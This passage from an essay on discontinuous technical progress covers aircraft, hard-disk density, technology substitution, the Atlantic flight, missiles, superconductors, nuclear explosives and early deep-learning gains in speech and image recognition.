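Progress had already slowed in the late 1930s, so Constant's anomaly was becoming an ordinary one by the time a jet flew. The Meteor's record was about 15 years ahead of the trend at the 1934–39 rate, but about four years ahead at the average rate for 1923–39. Nobody set an official record during the war, so the chart shows several years of development as one step.

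Between 1945 and 1965 the speed record rose by about 120 km/h a year, several times the rate of the propeller era. Jet engines were only part of the reason. The F-86 also had swept-back wings, which delay the formation of shock waves. Record attempts took place close to the ground until 1955, when a rule change let pilots fly at high altitude, where thin air causes less drag.

The record then stalled again. The SR-71's 1976 speed still stands, partly because air forces and airlines had little use for anything faster. Piston-engined propeller aircraft improved only slightly after the jet arrived. The Messerschmitt's 1939 speed remained the piston-engine record until 1969, when a modified Grumman Bearcat beat it by about 20 km/h.

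### Changing one part of a hard disk

A hard disk stores data as tiny magnetised regions on a spinning platter. A head floats just above the surface on a film of air, magnetising the regions to write data and detecting their magnetism to read it. The usual performance metric is areal density, the number of bits per inch of track multiplied by the number of tracks per inch. IBM's first disk drive, the RAMAC of 1956, had 100 bits per inch of track and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch.

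The table gives this metric for well-known drives that mark changes of technology. These drives were not always the densest on sale, so the growth rates are approximate.

| Year | Drive | New part | Million bits per square inch | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | IBM RAMAC | | 0.002 | |
| 1979 | IBM 3370 | Thin-film head | 7.7 | 43% |
| 1991 | IBM 0663 | Magnetoresistive head | about 130 | 27% |
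| 1997 | IBM Deskstar 16GP | Giant magnetoresistive head | 2,690 | 65% |
| 2005 | Toshiba 1.8-inch drive | Perpendicular recording | 133,000 | 63% |
| 2011 | Seagate 3.5-inch drive | | 625,000 | 29% |

Early heads were coils wound on a core of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic that workers had to machine into shape. Manufacturers instead made thin-film heads with the chemical and optical methods used to make chips, which allowed much smaller parts. During the 1980s, they also replaced the platters' coating of iron-oxide particles with a thin film of metal.

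Growth nevertheless slowed during the 1980s. Drives read data with a coil, which produces a voltage when the magnetic field through it changes, so smaller bits gave a weaker signal. A magnetoresistive head detects the field directly, using a strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes by about 2 percent in a magnetic field. Drives still wrote with a coil, and the motor, arm and spinning platter worked as before, but engineers could now design the reading and writing parts separately. After IBM introduced such heads in disk drives in 1991, growth more than doubled to about 65 percent a year.

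Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg independently discovered a much stronger effect, giant magnetoresistance, in 1988. It occurs in stacks of magnetic layers a few atoms thick. Current passes more easily when neighbouring layers are magnetised in the same direction, so a weak field that turns one layer's magnetisation clearly changes the resistance. Density roughly doubled every year from 1997 until about 2002, then grew much more slowly. The average of 63 percent for 1997–2005 does not show this slowdown.

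### The limit set by heat

By then reading the data was no longer the only difficulty. Each bit covers many magnetic grains, and it needs enough of them to give a clean signal, so smaller bits require smaller grains. Heat can flip a grain's magnetism at random if the grain is too small. Its average lifetime is

τ = τ0 × e^(KV / kT)

K measures how strongly the material resists a change in magnetic direction, V is the grain's volume, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and τ0 is about a billionth of a second. If KV/kT is 60, the grain keeps its direction for about 3.6 billion years. Halving the volume reduces the ratio to 30 and the lifetime to three hours.

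A material with a higher K would solve this, but the head's magnetic field might then be too weak to write on it. Engineers therefore have to balance making the grains small, keeping them stable and being able to write on them. Drives at the time used magnetised regions that lay flat along the track, and in 1997 Stanley Charap and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that this method would reach its limit at about 36 billion bits per square inch. Drives of this type had reached about 100 billion by 2005, partly because of platters that coupled two magnetic layers through a film of ruthenium three atoms thick.

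Perpendicular recording magnetises regions at right angles to the disk's surface. A soft magnetic layer beneath them strengthens the writing field, so manufacturers can use materials with a higher K and smaller grains. Toshiba's first perpendicular drive held 40 gigabytes per platter, compared with 30 for its predecessor. The increase was modest, but perpendicular recording let density keep growing at roughly 30 percent a year until the early 2010s.

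Then progress slowed to a fraction of that rate, far below what the industry expected from Kryder's law, its name for rapid exponential growth in density. A standard 3.5-inch platter held 1 terabyte in 2011 and 2.4 terabytes in late 2023, an increase of less than 8 percent a year. Buyers noticed less of a stall because manufacturers put more platters into each drive. Going from four 1-terabyte platters to ten 2.4-terabyte platters raises capacity sixfold, from 4 to 24 terabytes, while density rises 2.4 times. To fit the extra platters, manufacturers filled the drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air and allows thinner platters to sit closer together.

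Physics was probably not the only cause. Mergers had left three manufacturers by 2012, and as flash memory replaced hard disks in laptops, companies had fewer drives over which to spread their research costs.

Heat-assisted magnetic recording resolves the conflict by writing data at a much higher temperature than the one at which it is stored. A laser in the head heats a tiny spot on the platter to more than 400°C for about a nanosecond. The material is easy to magnetise while hot and very stable once it cools. Seagate shipped small numbers of heat-assisted drives in 2020 and announced a volume product with ten 3-terabyte platters in January 2024. Each platter held 25 percent more than the best conventional one, a gain that would have taken about three years at the rate of the preceding decade.

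It is less clear that the earlier rate of improvement has returned. In October 2025 Seagate reported shipping more than a million heat-assisted drives in a quarter, and it planned to increase production of models with over 4 terabytes per platter in the first half of 2026. Going from 3 to 4 terabytes per platter by then works out at about 13 percent a year, faster than in the 2010s but much slower than in the 1990s. Western Digital was still selling drives without the technology and planned to mass-produce heat-assisted drives in 2027.

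### From demonstration to production

All of these technologies existed in laboratories long before customers could buy them.

| Technology | Early milestone | First volume disk drive | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-film heads | Mid-1960s: IBM begins development | 1979 | about 14 |
| Magnetoresistive heads | About 1970: Robert Hunt of Ampex proposes the design | 1991 | about 20 |
| Giant magnetoresistive heads | 1988: discovery of the effect | 1997 | 9 |
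| Perpendicular recording | 1977: Shun-ichi Iwasaki proposes it for high densities | 2005 | 28 |
| Heat-assisted recording | 2012: Seagate demonstrates a trillion bits per square inch | 2024 | 12 |

The delays are not strictly comparable because they are counted from different milestones, ranging from a proposal to a working demonstration. Heat-assisted recording, for example, would have a much longer delay if counted from the idea. Delays are shorter when counted from a demonstration of density. IBM recorded a billion bits per square inch in its laboratory in 1989, and its products reached that density about seven years later.

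Giant magnetoresistance had the shortest delay even though it began as a discovery in basic physics. It replaced a sensor that manufacturers already knew how to build into a head. Perpendicular recording required new platters and new writing heads that worked together, and conventional recording kept getting better in the meantime, so for years no manufacturer had to make the change. A laboratory result therefore shows forecasters that a restart is possible, but when it happens depends partly on how much of the existing machine must change and how quickly the old method is still improving.

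### Did early switching pay?

Disk makers in the 1980s had to decide when to give up on ferrite heads. Clayton Christensen examined such decisions in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). He found that the performance of individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different points for different companies. IBM moved to thin-film heads in 1979, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept refining ferrite heads and reached much higher densities with them than IBM had.

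If physics alone caused the flattening, companies with access to the same materials should have reached it at about the same density. Christensen suggested that expectations could also cause flattening, because engineers who expected a component to mature would put less work into it. Henderson reached a similar conclusion about lithography, but the disk industry provides better evidence because several companies faced the same choice at the same time.

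Companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that extended the old ones. This counts against Foster's advice to watch for a flattening curve and then switch to the next technology. But Fujitsu and Hitachi may have stayed with ferrite because they were unusually good at it, and a less skilled company that copied them might have fallen behind.

Established companies also led the changes in components. New entrants were at a disadvantage, understandably, since a part can take more than ten years to develop and must fit into an existing product. They did better when the arrangement of the whole drive changed, as it did with smaller drives for new kinds of computer. The turbojet resembles this second pattern, at least in who began it. Meher-Homji points out that no major engine manufacturer started the work in Britain or Germany. Traditional companies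 took control once the idea was shown to work, and Whittle's firm had to stop developing new engines and do only research.

### Four speeds of replacement

A better technology may take over within a few years, or never. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied ten new generations of lithography equipment, introduced between 1972 and 2009, to explain the difference. They measured the time from each generation's first commercial sale until it held the dominant share of the market. Each generation promised higher performance than the market leader, and customers knew about it and wanted better equipment. The outcomes still ranged from rapid replacement to none.

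Their explanation depends on a distinction between performance as developed and performance as used. An electric car's battery and design determine its performance as developed, but its performance as used also depends on where it can be charged. A new technology can therefore be better as developed and worse as used, because something it needs from another supplier isn't ready. Meanwhile the old technology may still improve, sometimes with help from its own suppliers.

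Combining these two conditions gives four regimes.

| Regime | Obstacles around the new technology | Room to improve the old one | Expected replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction | Few | Little | Fast |
| Robust coexistence | Few | Much | Gradual, with both in use for a long time |
| Illusion of resilience | Many | Little | Delayed, then fast once the obstacles go |
| Robust resilience | Many | Much | Slowest |

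X-ray lithography faced both problems, because its masks were not ready and optical machines kept improving. Flash memory and hard disks look more like a case of robust coexistence. Flash worked in existing computers with little trouble, but hard disks remained much cheaper per terabyte and stayed in use in data centres.

The illusion of resilience is the most awkward case for a forecaster. The old technology has nearly stopped improving, but it keeps its sales and may look secure. It survives only because the new technology still lacks a part it needs, and its market can collapse soon after that part becomes available. A forecaster can't distinguish this case from robust resilience, in which the old technology is still improving, by looking at sales figures alone.

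Adner and Kapoor report strong support for the framework. But the ten cases are spread over four regimes, which leaves very few in each, and all come from one industry with well-informed customers. It is also much easier to judge in hindsight whether an obstacle was serious or an old technology had room to improve. The lithography experts of 1977 thought optical machines had little room left, so they would have put them in the wrong row.

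### The sailing ship effect

Some writers claim that old technologies improve because new ones threaten them. They call this the sailing ship effect, after the belief that competition from steam drove nineteenth-century builders to make their best sailing ships. The idea goes back at least to S. C. Gilfillan's work on the history of ships in the 1930s. If it is right, the arrival of a rival should lift the old technology's performance above its earlier trend, and anyone who extrapolated that trend would predict its replacement too early.

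Sailing ships improved during the age of steam, but that doesn't show that competition from steam caused the improvement. Builders adopted iron and then steel hulls, wire rigging and equipment that let smaller crews handle larger ships. Sail also survived for decades on long routes, where early steamships needed too much of their cargo space for coal.

John Howells (2002) re-examined the cases that writers had cited for the sailing ship effect and found it much rarer than they supposed. Sandro Mendonça (2013) studied the shipping history and argued that much of the improvement in sailing ships came before steamships were a serious threat on ocean routes. Builders had other reasons to improve their ships, including competition with one another for valuable cargo. Whether or not steam motivated them, it also helped sail directly, through cheaper iron and through tugs that moved large sailing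 ships in and out of harbour.

Averages can also make an old technology seem to improve in response to a rival. Suppose fuel injection replaces the carburettor in powerful cars first, and carburettors survive only in small ones. The average car with a carburettor then uses less fuel, even if carburettors haven't improved. A fair test has to follow the old technology in the same use over time and check whether work on it increased after its makers learned of the rival.

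Most of the piston aircraft engine's final rise in power doesn't pass this test. Adner and Kapoor, citing Constant, attribute the engine's progress between 1910 and 1945 partly to component makers such as General Electric and to better fuels and lubricants from oil companies such as Shell. Military demand for faster aircraft gave engine makers a strong incentive throughout the war. Even Langley's jet researchers had no firm news of the turbojet until 1943, so it can hardly have spurred most of the American work on piston engines before then.

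## Hidden curves and unforeseen discoveries: flight, missiles and superconductors

Wartime secrecy hid the turbojet from most of the engineers whose work it would overtake. Other technologies developed in public but still caused a sudden jump when they became able to do the job of the machines they replaced. Published figures would have supported a forecast that aircraft would cross the Atlantic much faster than ships, and later that missiles would be much faster than aircraft. No such figures would have supported a forecast of the ceramics that transformed superconductivity in 1986 and 1987.

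### How a threshold hides progress

Suppose an old technology holds a record and improves slowly. A newer technology improves faster on the same performance metric, but its results don't count because it fails a second requirement. Even after it passes the old technology, the record doesn't reflect its lead, which grows until engineers meet the second requirement. The record then jumps to the level the newer technology has already reached.

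The size of the jump is

jump in years = (new level − old record) / old yearly gain − years since the old record

The jump is large if the newer technology is better than the old one for a long time before it qualifies, or if the old one was improving very slowly. There is no jump if the newer technology qualifies before it overtakes the old one.

### Across the Atlantic

When steamships began regular Atlantic passenger services in the late 1830s, they took more than ten days to cross, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. By the 1870s they took about six. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest liner, so the speed records are unusually complete. The fastest liner of 1909 averaged about 26 knots (48 km/h), and its record still stood ten years later.

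In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber 3,040 km from Newfoundland to Ireland in just under 16 hours. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected cases of abrupt technical progress, puts their speed at 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the previous trend in crossing speeds. This implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. The flight beat the last record, set by a ship ten years earlier, by about 80 knots. A gain that size would have taken ships about 360 years, and ten of those had already passed.

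The second requirement was range. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, as fast as the liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Instead, aircraft got faster for 16 years before one could fly far enough. Stopping to refuel did not help. An American flying boat that crossed by way of the Azores in May 1919 made six stops and took 23 days.

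The table shows the best speeds and distances aircraft had achieved by the eve of the First World War. Different aircraft usually held the two records.

| Year | Speed (km/h) | Distance without landing (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 61 | 39 |
| 1909 | 77 | 234 |
| 1911 | 141 | 740 |
| 1913 | 204 | 1,021 |
| June 1914 | 217 | 1,900 |

A forecaster in July 1914 could have estimated the date of the Atlantic crossing simply by extending the last column to 3,040 km. If distance kept growing by the same percentage each year as it had since late 1909, an aircraft would cross in mid-1915. If distance grew by the same number of kilometres each year, the crossing would come in the summer of 1917. The war then put the *Daily Mail*'s large cash prize for the crossing on hold, but it also produced better bombers, including the one Alcock and Brown flew, so its net effect on the date is unclear.

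The size of the jump was easier to forecast. In February 1914 Karl Ingold stayed in the air for 16 hours and 20 minutes, longer than Alcock and Brown would later take to cross the Atlantic. He covered only 1,699 km because his aircraft averaged 104 km/h. Even at that speed, an aircraft with enough fuel would have crossed the ocean twice as fast as a liner. A crossing like that in 1915 would have been a jump of about 130 years.

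Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight across the Atlantic was a jump in the speed of ocean travel but part of steady progress in aviation, since their average speed was below the aircraft record of 1913. Crossing speeds also rose faster after the flight. By 1945 a Lockheed Constellation had crossed at 288 knots, an average gain of 7 knots a year since 1919, about thirty times the rate for ships.

### A missile's range determines its speed

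Until the 1950s, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by piloted aircraft. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the missile travelled at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

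An aircraft with enough fuel can cross an ocean slowly, but a ballistic missile can't. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, and it then coasts like a thrown stone, so it must already be moving fast enough to reach the other side. A missile travels farthest for a given launch speed v when it climbs at 45 degrees. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth,

range = v² / g

speed over the ground = v / √2 = √(g × range / 2)

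where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For Alcock and Brown's 3,040 km, the speed over the ground comes to 3,860 metres per second, or about 7,500 knots. Allowing for the Earth's curvature lowers this by roughly an eighth. Grace gets about 7,000 knots for the shortest crossing.

The jump is certain even though the R-7's exact speed is unknown. AI Impacts calculates that the jump would fall below 100 years only if the missile travelled at less than 2,314 knots. A missile that slow would land within 300 km of its launch site.

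The rocket's hidden curve was visible by the end of the Second World War. Germany's V-2 reached an altitude of 85 km in 1942 and 175 km in 1944, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). By the formula above, a rocket fired at 45 degrees can travel about twice as far along the ground as it can climb when fired straight up. The V-2 of 1944 could therefore cover about 350 km at a ground speed of roughly 2,500 knots, almost nine times the speed of the Constellation that crossed the Atlantic a year later. Because range grows with the square of speed, a rocket needed only about three times the V-2's speed to go nine times as far.

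Grace concludes that someone watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. The prediction depended on rockets improving faster than aircraft. If aircraft had improved as quickly, they would have been crossing at thousands of knots by the time a missile could make the trip, and the record would have barely moved.

The date was again harder to forecast. The V-2's altitude doubled in two years. If it had kept doubling at that rate, a rocket would have had enough range by about 1950, seven years before one did. Two flights from a wartime programme are a poor basis for a trend, and a useful missile also had to carry a heavy warhead and protect it from the heat of re-entry.

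### Superconductors before 1986

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below its critical temperature, which physicists measure in kelvin (K), starting from absolute zero at −273°C. The performance metric is the highest critical temperature of any known material. Raising it matters because superconductors need a coolant. Liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, can cool materials with critical temperatures above that point, and it is far cheaper than the liquid helium that early superconductors required.

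The table combines records at ordinary pressure from *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) and *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (AI Impacts).

| Year | Material | Critical temperature (K) | Gain per year since the previous row (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 | |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 | 0.4 |
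| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| 1986 | Lanthanum-barium-copper oxide | 35 | 0.9 |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper oxide | 93 | 58 |
| 1993 | Mercury-barium-calcium-copper oxide | 133 | 7 |
| 2026 | The same compound after pressure treatment | 151 | 0.5 |

Progress was slow for six decades and then stopped. Niobium-germanium set a record in 1973, according to a presentation at the National Academies, or in 1974, according to Deng and colleagues, and the record stood until 1986. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, then found superconductivity in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. AI Impacts lists its critical temperature as 35 K, and Grace gives about 30 K. Such figures can differ because resistance falls over a range of temperatures, and some researchers report the temperature where it starts to fall while others report the temperature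 where it reaches zero.

AI Impacts counts the 1986 ceramic as a jump of 26 years. The discovery was surprising mostly because most ceramics are insulators. The larger jump, of 140 years, came in 1987 with a related compound containing yttrium that superconducted at 93 K, well above the boiling point of nitrogen.

### Did theory forbid it?

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity with BCS theory. Electrons normally repel one another, but atomic vibrations in a crystal can bind them weakly into pairs, which move without resistance. Grace writes that people understood the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K, and AI Impacts cites a University of Cambridge teaching site for the same limit. These are later summaries, so they are weak evidence of how many physicists in 1985 thought the limit was firm.

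The theory's basic formula contains no such limit:

critical temperature = 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

Here θ is the frequency of the crystal's fastest vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the attraction between electrons. If θ is 300 K and λ is 0.3, the critical temperature is 12 K. Raising λ to 0.4 gives 28 K, and raising it to 0.5 gives 46 K, although the formula becomes unreliable as the attraction gets stronger. Faster vibrations also raise the critical temperature, to 40 K if θ is 1,000 K and λ is still 0.3.

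A ceiling near 30 K therefore came from judgements about which values of θ and λ real materials could have. In 1968 William McMillan of Bell Laboratories extended the theory to stronger attraction and estimated a maximum of about 40 K for the most promising family of materials then known. In 1975, eleven years before the discovery, Philip Allen and Robert Dynes gave good reason to doubt the limit by showing that the ceiling in McMillan's formula came from an approximation and that the underlying theory allowed higher temperatures.

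Later discoveries exceeded the limit but were consistent with the theory. In 2001 researchers in Japan found that magnesium diboride, a compound chemists had known since the 1950s, superconducts at 39 K. Its electrons pair through lattice vibrations, as BCS theory describes. In 2025, *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, a paper from the Centro de Física de Materiales, still treated the maximum for such materials as an open question.

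The copper-oxide ceramics also showed that people had treated an estimate for one mechanism as a limit on all of them. Most physicists think that something other than crystal vibrations binds the electrons in these ceramics, although they still disagree about what it is. If they are right, a limit derived from vibrations would not apply to such materials even if it were correct. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, had learned of a real obstacle from theory, in what Constant called a presumptive anomaly.

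Even a correct reading of the theory would not have been enough for a forecast, because it could show that higher temperatures were possible but not that copper oxides would reach them. Chemists already knew of a few oxides that superconducted, the best of them up to about 13 K. Bednorz and Müller therefore had some reason to look among oxides, but nobody had a rising series of results to extrapolate.

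The 1987 compound was less of a surprise to people in the field. Ching-Wu Chu's group in Houston found that squeezing the 1986 ceramic raised its critical temperature considerably. Chu and his collaborators then replaced lanthanum with yttrium, whose smaller atoms might have a similar effect without outside pressure. They had reason to expect an improvement but could not have calculated that it would be almost 60 K.

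### The restart stalls

Grace describes the copper oxides as a striking case of a new technology bringing a new rate of progress more than a single jump. AI Impacts puts the rates at 0.41 K a year before the 1987 compound and 5.7 K a year afterwards. The 0.41 figure appears to include the 1986 ceramic, since the average from 1911 to 1973 is 0.31 K a year.

The faster rate did not last at ordinary pressure, where the record reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years. Researchers working at very high pressure kept finding higher critical temperatures. The 133 K compound superconducts at up to 164 K under 31 gigapascals, about 300,000 times atmospheric pressure. In 2019 a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen superconducted at up to 260 K under 190 gigapascals. Hydrogen atoms are very light and vibrate fast, which favours a high critical temperature in BCS theory. The National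 Academies presentation lists a 2025 result of 296 K, or 23°C, at 260 gigapascals.

High-pressure superconductors therefore have a hidden curve too. They are far ahead on temperature but fail a second requirement because they only work in a press. In March 2026 Deng, Chu and colleagues reported a way around this for one material. They squeezed tiny crystals of the 133 K compound between diamonds, cooled them to 4.2 K and quickly released the pressure. One crystal that had superconducted up to 158 K under 18.9 gigapascals still superconducted up to 151 K after the release. When they released the pressure at 77 K instead, a crystal superconducted only up to 139 K.

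The treated material is fragile. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that it remains stable for at least about three days at 77 K. When Deng and colleagues warmed one sample to room temperature, its critical temperature fell from 147 to 143 K. They also saw a possible sign of superconductivity at 172 K in another sample but could not reproduce it. The 151 K result has better support, because several crystals gave values between 147 and 151 K and stronger currents lowered the transition temperature, as they do in a superconductor. These results all come from one group, and other laboratories will need to repeat them.

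The gain of 18 K over 33 years averages about 0.5 K a year, not much faster than progress before 1986. Preserving the hydrogen compounds in the same way would bring a far larger jump. The Atlantic case gives only limited grounds for expecting this, because by 1914 aircraft had already flown almost two-thirds of the necessary distance and their range was rising every year, whereas the hydrogen compounds need several times the pressure used in the Houston experiments, and a method that preserves a copper oxide may not preserve them.

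### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear weapons combine a new physical phenomenon with a threshold. The usual metric for explosives is relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Chemists had raised it from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

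A nuclear explosion requires a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. Suppose a million atoms split, and each causes an average of 0.9 further splits. After 100 rounds, only about 27 atoms are splitting. If the average is 1.1, the number grows to about 14 billion. The average depends on how many neutrons escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of them escapes. The reaction therefore grows only above a certain mass, called the critical mass, and dies out below it.

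Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that the critical mass threshold and the jump in effectiveness are separate matters. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the huge gap between nuclear and chemical energy. The critical mass explains why no series of weak nuclear explosives came first, since uranium below that mass is not an explosive. Aircraft, by contrast, improved for years before they could cross the Atlantic.

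Few people could have forecast the atomic bomb in the mid-1930s. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists did not generally think such weapons possible until a few years before their use. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, and expectations changed quickly. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* reports that Rudolf Peierls published a theory of critical mass in the autumn of 1939 but left numbers out of his formulas because nobody knew the values well enough.

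A few months later, Otto Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with a large amount of pure uranium-235, the lighter and much rarer form of the metal. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that a bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They estimated the critical mass at about one pound and proposed keeping the uranium in two smaller parts until detonation. They feared Germany might be working on the same idea, since "all the theoretical data bearing on this problem are published".

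Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, roughly a hundred times their estimate. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound. Their error made the technology look easier than it was, unlike the errors in the lithography forecasts. They thought that separating enough uranium might take several months in the best case, and warned that a larger critical mass would make the work harder.

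The American programme to build the bomb cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and about 90 percent of the money went on factories and producing the nuclear material. Grace (2015) suggests that governments may have spent so much because they could already foresee a large jump, rather than the jump resulting from the spending. The need for a critical mass supports her suggestion, because a country that produced only half the necessary uranium would have had no weapon.

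Explosive power per dollar, however, does not seem to have jumped in 1945. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920 and that an extra atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with the cost of the whole programme included. These figures are rough, and the one for TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

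### Five years earlier

The cases differ in how much an informed person could have known five years before each advance.

| Advance | Date of forecast | Known by then | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic flight, 1919 | 1914 | Aircraft were over four times as fast as liners, and their range was growing quickly | How war would affect the date |
| Ballistic missile, 1957 | 1952 | Rockets were far faster than aircraft, and a longer range would require still more speed | When a rocket could carry a warhead far enough |
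| Nuclear bomb, 1945 | 1940 | Uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and the energy would be enormous | The true critical mass, and the cost of producing it |
| 151 K superconductor, 2026 | 2021 | The same compound reached 164 K under pressure | Whether it would stay superconducting at such temperatures without pressure |
| 93 K superconductor, 1987 | 1982 | A few oxides superconducted at low temperatures | That copper oxides superconduct at all |

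A forecaster could have used public data and simple arithmetic to estimate the size of the jump for the flight and the missile. The basic physics of the bomb was also public, but the calculation that made it urgent was secret. For the 93 K compound, the best forecast available in 1982 was that the stall might end some day.

The table's order depends on the choice of five years' notice. With seven years' notice, the bomb would move to the bottom beside the 93 K compound, because nobody knew seven years before Hiroshima that uranium atoms could split. With only a few months' notice, the compound would move up, because Chu's pressure experiments had already shown that the 1986 ceramic could be improved.

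Hidden curves also look more useful in hindsight than they are, because the flight and the missile are cases in which the newer technology eventually qualified. The performance of the 133 K compound under pressure was public from the mid-1990s, but anyone who took it as a sign of an imminent jump at ordinary pressure would have waited about thirty years for a gain of 18 K.

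## Restarts in machine learning, 2012 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are shared tests with published scores. These scores make restarts easier to date in machine learning than in aircraft or superconductors. But most benchmarks have a maximum score, so the best recorded result must level off even if the technology keeps improving. Many are also used for only a few years, which leaves a short trend against which to measure a jump. Both problems affect the best-known case, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

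### Speech recognition

Speech researchers usually measure progress by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken

By 2010 some observers thought progress in speech recognition had ended. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, drawing on an article by Robert Fortner that declared the field dead, claimed that accuracy had peaked at 80 percent in 2001, was no higher in 2006, and had not improved with more data and computing power. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* rejected Fortner's claim, and the Speech Technology column *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon.

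Speech recognisers of the time cut a recording into short slices. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each slice matched each possible speech sound, and a hidden Markov model handled the order and timing of the sounds. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) described how four research groups replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep neural network and kept the hidden Markov model.

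A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's errors and adjusts it. A deep network has several "hidden" layers between input and output.

The table shows the effect of each change on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations. All of these systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech.

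| Component that matches sounds | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture model | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| The same, with ten neighbouring slices as extra input | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| The same, with more accurate training labels | 18.6% |
| The same, with about two-thirds of the weights removed | 18.5% |

The simplest network performed worse than the method it was meant to replace. Adding layers produced the largest improvement, about six points. All the networks started with about 45 million weights, so the deeper network's advantage did not come from having more weights.

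Deep networks cut errors by about a third on Switchboard but by less on other tasks: 23 percent on Google's voice input, 16 percent on Bing voice search, 9 percent on YouTube videos and 7 percent on broadcast news. The older method also reached an error rate of 18.6 percent on Switchboard when researchers gave it 2,000 hours of speech and let it adapt to each speaker. This casts doubt on the claim that more data made no difference, although the adaptation contributed too.

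Speech recognition error rates kept falling. On a Switchboard test set from 2000, the Gaussian system had an error rate of 23.6 percent and the first deep networks 16.1 percent. Microsoft later reached 6.3 percent, then 5.1 percent in August 2017, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017). Microsoft called this human parity. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) disputed such claims, noting that the test consisted of 40 conversations between native English speakers.

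The gain from this restart can't be reliably converted into years of progress at the earlier rate. If accuracy really had been flat since 2001, that rate was zero, and no number of years would have produced the gain.

Few specialists had expected neural networks to produce the improvement in speech recognition. Researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer two decades earlier, with some success, but neither the computers nor the training methods could handle many layers and large amounts of data. According to Hinton and colleagues, Gaussian mixtures worked so well that any new method had difficulty beating them.

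### Image recognition and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. The main metric was top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

The table combines results from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

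| Year | Best top-5 error | Fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 21% |

There was a hint of a stall, though two years of results can't establish one. The best 2012 entry that used the older methods had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. Those methods relied on hand-designed features, such as descriptions of the edges in a small patch of the picture. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and there was only one in 2012.

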